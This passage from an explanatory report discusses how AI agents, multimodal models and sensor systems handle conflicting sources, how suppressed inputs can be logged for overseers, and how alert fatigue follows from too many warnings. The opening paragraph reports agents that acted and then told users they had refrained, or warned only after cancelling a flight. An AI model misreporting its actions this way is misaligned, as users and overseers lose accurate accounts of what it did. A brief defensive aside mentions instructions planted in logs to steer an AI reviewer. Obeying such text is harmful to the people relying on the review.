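The agents' final messages were also unreliable accounts of what they had done. Across tasks that called for abstention, agents declined properly in 59.9% of runs and went ahead without comment in 19.7%. In 17.8%, they took no harmful action but didn't tell the user anything was wrong. In the remaining 2.6%, the agent acted and then told the user it had refrained, or reported a problem only when it was too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Someone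 who read only the final message in such a case would think the system had worked. A record of conflicts should therefore come from the software that logs the agent's actions, not from the agent's summary.

### Wrong data without an error message

A tool can also return a false value in a normal format. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared such failures with open ones. They built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools and made chosen tools fail in fixed ways. Explicit failures returned an error such as "404", while implicit failures returned correctly structured output with false content, such as a negative number of items in stock. Some failures went away if the agent tried again, and others were permanent.

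The test covered nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1. Even when the prompt warned them about faulty tools, they recovered from implicit failures 37 percentage points less often than from explicit ones. For temporary faults, they recovered on average 81% of the time when the tool reported an error and about 28% of the time when it returned a plausible but false result.

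Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when all the tools worked and 6% when one returned wrong data. With the warning, it completed between 25% and 28% of tasks when a tool returned wrong data. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved more, from 7% to 43% on temporary faults, but fell well short of its 71% with working tools. The warning is worth including because it adds only one paragraph to a prompt, but it does not come close to solving the problem.

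Zhu and colleagues measured recovery, which could mean trying again, using another tool, or giving up on an impossible task. They did not measure whether the agent told anyone about the problem. An agent that quietly switches to a second stock database counts as recovered, and the shop may go on using the broken one for months. An ordinary monitoring dashboard wouldn't reveal the fault either, because it counts error codes and the broken database never sent one.

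### How often models mention a disagreement

When answering questions, multimodal models rarely mention that their sources disagree. In *Tri-PvP*, Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 8,000 items in which an image, a sound and a text each supported a different answer, such as a dog, a cat and a sheep. The questions were open-ended and didn't direct the model to any one source. No source was more reliable than the others, so the appropriate response was to point out the conflict, list all three answers without choosing, or decline.

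The image could be a photograph or a written statement shown as a picture, and the sound could be a real recording or a spoken statement. The table gives the percentage of appropriate answers. The last column counts only answers that explicitly acknowledged the disagreement, calculated from Piao and colleagues' breakdown.

| Model | Photograph and real recording | Written and spoken statements | Statements: disagreement acknowledged |
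|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.7 | 11.6 | 7.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.0 | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 4.3 | 13.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 8.6 | 60.1 | 45.5 |

For Qwen2.5-Omni, the first figure is an average over six orders of the inputs. This model is the oldest in the group and discloses the most, so newer models do not necessarily disclose more. In most of the other cases, the models gave the answer that matched the image.

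The measure excludes answers that mention a conflict and then dismiss one source, such as "the audio suggests fear, but the visual evidence clearly shows anger". A user who read that would know about the disagreement, so true disclosure rates are probably somewhat higher. For the three models that reasoned before answering, the researchers judged only the final answers, and a conflict that appears only in the reasoning may never reach the user.

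Weakening a dominant source can sometimes lead a model to mention the others instead of hiding the conflict, as one experiment with Gemma 4 suggests. The researchers ran the model once on the full input and once on the sound and question alone, then pushed its word choices away from the first run and toward the second. This reduced the image's influence and raised the rate of appropriate responses from 7.2% to 38.6% for the written and spoken statements, but only from 2.0% to 5.0% for a photograph and a real recording. The result is modest and comes from one small model, and some of the added responses may be refusals.

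### What to write down

A designer can withhold a source from the model and still record everything an overseer would need to reconstruct the decision. The example below shows what such a record might contain for the smartwatch. It uses the reliabilities assumed above for the motion sensor and message, and an invented rule.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and question | 14:32. What is the wearer doing? |
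| Raw motion data | Acceleration and rotation readings, 14:32:00 to 14:32:59, stored unaltered |
| Raw message | "I'm sitting at my desk", received 14:32:20 |
| Answer from motion data alone | Walking, 90% |
| Answer from message alone | Sitting, 70% |
| Answer from both together | Walking, 79% |
| Answer from neither | Sitting (the model's default guess) |
| Rule that fired | Drop a message that contradicts a motion reading of 85% or more |
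| Source withheld from the model | The message |
| Answer logged | Walking |
| Condition for readmission | Consider the next message normally. If 5 of 10 messages trigger this rule, stop dropping them and ask the wearer |
| Who was told | Nobody; record stored |
| What the wearer was really doing | Not known |

The raw values matter because every other field depends on somebody's interpretation. "Walking, 90%" is the output of a classifier, and the classifier may be at fault. If the company finds next year that its software misclassifies typing as walking, it can run a corrected version over the stored acceleration readings, but not over a stored percentage. Stolarski's group could similarly return to the satellite data.

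A reviewer can compare the four separate answers to see whether suppression changed the model's answer. In this case it didn't, because both sources together also favor walking, though with less confidence. If the wearer's messages were 95% reliable, the two sources together would favor sitting, and the record would show that the rule had reversed the answer. A reviewer with little time could read only the reversals. The answer given without either source shows whether training had left the model favoring one side before it saw any evidence.

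Naming the rule lets an engineer find every other case where it fired. Without the name, a bad threshold looks like many unrelated mistakes.

A rule for when to readmit an excluded source keeps a temporary exclusion from becoming permanent through neglect. The simplest rule is an expiry time, such as the end of the flight in the revised 737 MAX software. Counting repeated conflicts is better for detecting that a sensor has failed or that conditions have changed. The rule should not require the excluded source to agree with the retained one again, because if the excluded source is correctly reporting a change, their readings will continue to conflict.

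The last field is usually empty, but filling it in for even a small share of records lets the company test its rule. If the assumed reliabilities are correct, the watch should be right in about 79% of conflicts like this one. Suppose the company asks 200 wearers afterward and finds that the watch was right 140 times, or 70%. It expected about 159, and chance alone would rarely shift the count by more than about 12. So the company has overestimated the watch, underestimated the messages, or wrongly assumed that their errors are independent. It could not have discovered this if it had discarded the messages.

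### Where a record falls short

A record can include only what the system collected. Tesla's cars without radar have no radar readings to store. A conflict that the detector misses also leaves no entry unless the software keeps some cases that seemed normal, and even then missed conflicts are hard to find. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, the 8,920 unflagged messages included 10 real conflicts, so a reviewer would have to read about 900 messages to find one.

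A full record of separate answers can also quadruple the computing needed for a question, because a language model needs one run with each source, one with both, and one with neither. Recording the extra answers only when a detector raises a flag keeps the added computing manageable. For a large model, even the separate answers are approximate, because its memory affects every run.

Keeping the withheld material creates risks. A wearer's messages may contain private information, and a company that stores every contradiction accumulates a record of times its customers seemed to be wrong about themselves. The company needs to set a date for deleting the raw data, which limits how long anyone can go back to it. The designer also has to keep the record away from the model, because the conflict will reach the model again in a different form if the agent can read its own logs or if a summary of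 them enters the next prompt. A document planted in a log could also contain instructions aimed at an AI system that reviews the log, so that system should get the structured fields first and the raw text only as quoted evidence.

None of this helps unless someone reads the records. NASA's flagged readings from October 1983 existed for months before the team noticed the pattern.

### Showing people what each source supports

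A designer could show each source's answer to the person making the decision, instead of keeping it in a log that few people open. Mishra and colleagues tested whether this helps in an experiment with 240 non-professionals who had experience buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings from a German website were reasonable or too high, using the photographs and specifications in each listing. Three car experts had already determined the right answers.

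The researchers asked GPT-5.1 for advice on each car listing three times, once with the photographs, once with the specifications, and once with both. All participants saw the overall advice from the third call, and half also saw the separate advice from the first two. Independently of this, half got short written explanations, which made four groups of 60.

The researchers chose listings so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time, both when the two separate assessments agreed and when they didn't. Any change in behavior would then come from seeing the agreement or disagreement, not from a difference in the advice's accuracy.

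The study's main measure was how often people followed the advice when it was right and overrode it when it was wrong. Showing the separate advice raised this by 2.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). The study was large enough to detect an effect of 3.7 points reliably, so a small benefit remains possible. Explanations raised it by about 3 points, which was significant. The group with the overall advice alone decided correctly 61.8% of the time and the group with everything 66.9%, both below the 75% they would have scored by accepting all the advice.

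That last comparison explains most of the improvement. People who saw the separate advice followed the AI more, and since the AI was usually right, they were right more often. They did not get better at recognizing its mistakes. The table separates the listings where the two assessments agreed from those where they disagreed.

| Listings and behavior | Overall advice only | With separate advice |
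|---|---:|---:|
| Assessments agree: followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Assessments agree: overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Assessments disagree: followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Assessments disagree: overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People were persuaded when they saw the two assessments agree, even if both were wrong, but seeing them disagree changed almost nothing. People gave the agreement too much weight. All the advice came from the same model, so a mistaken belief about a ten-year-old station wagon's value could appear in both assessments.

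This result is discouraging if displaying a conflict was supposed to be enough, but the experiment was a hard test in one respect. It was designed so that disagreement did not predict errors, and participants lost nothing by ignoring it. In many real systems disagreement does predict errors, and users might learn this over time. These participants could not have learned whether it did, because they received no feedback on their decisions. The researchers also didn't record whether people looked at the separate advice on each listing.

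Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate outputs only when they conflict, and telling people what the conflict implies about reliability. The first suggestion would remove the misleading reassurance. For the second, the smartwatch might display: "Your watch and your message disagree. When this happened before, the watch was right about four times in five." Supporting that figure would require the kind of record described above, with enough outcomes filled in. No experiment like this one has tested either suggestion yet.

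### Disclosure and alert fatigue

People stop responding to warnings when they receive too many, a problem known as alert fatigue. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and drug interactions. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed the research and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts. Many of those overrides were probably correct, since a warning about a combination the patient has taken safely for years isn't useful. But Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that doctors became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same patient visit. Too many warnings can therefore lead doctors to ignore a useful one.

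Alerts can also distract from one another in an emergency. After the two 737 MAX crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) criticized Boeing for assessing how pilots would respond to MCAS without accounting for the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. The Lion Air crew faced a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude while the nose kept dropping. Another message might have helped them identify the cause, or they might not have read it.

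A designer can reduce the number of alerts without hiding anything by recording every conflict and notifying people only about patterns. Alerting someone to every flag in the same 10,000 messages would produce 1,080 alerts, 990 of them false. If the messages come from 1,000 wearers who send ten each, the software could instead alert someone only when at least five of a wearer's ten messages trigger a flag. If flags occur independently at the usual rate of 10.8%, about 1 wearer in 430 would reach five by chance, so the company would get two or three false alerts instead of 990. If a broken watch conflicts with every message, the software will almost certainly raise an alert.

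The assumption of independence is the weak point. Someone who uses a treadmill desk will trigger the detector every working day, and the company will hear about the same person repeatedly. Asking that wearer once and storing the answer would solve this problem. The threshold also makes the software slow to detect a broken watch, because it takes at least five messages. That could be half a day, which is acceptable for an activity log.

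When a single conflict could be an emergency, the software should contact someone immediately, whatever its rule about dropping messages. An example is the wearer writing "I've fallen and can't get up" while the watch records steady walking. With this detector, only about 1 flag in 12 is real, so a relative might make 11 unnecessary calls for each one that matters. Most families would accept that many false alarms for a fall, though almost none would for a step count.
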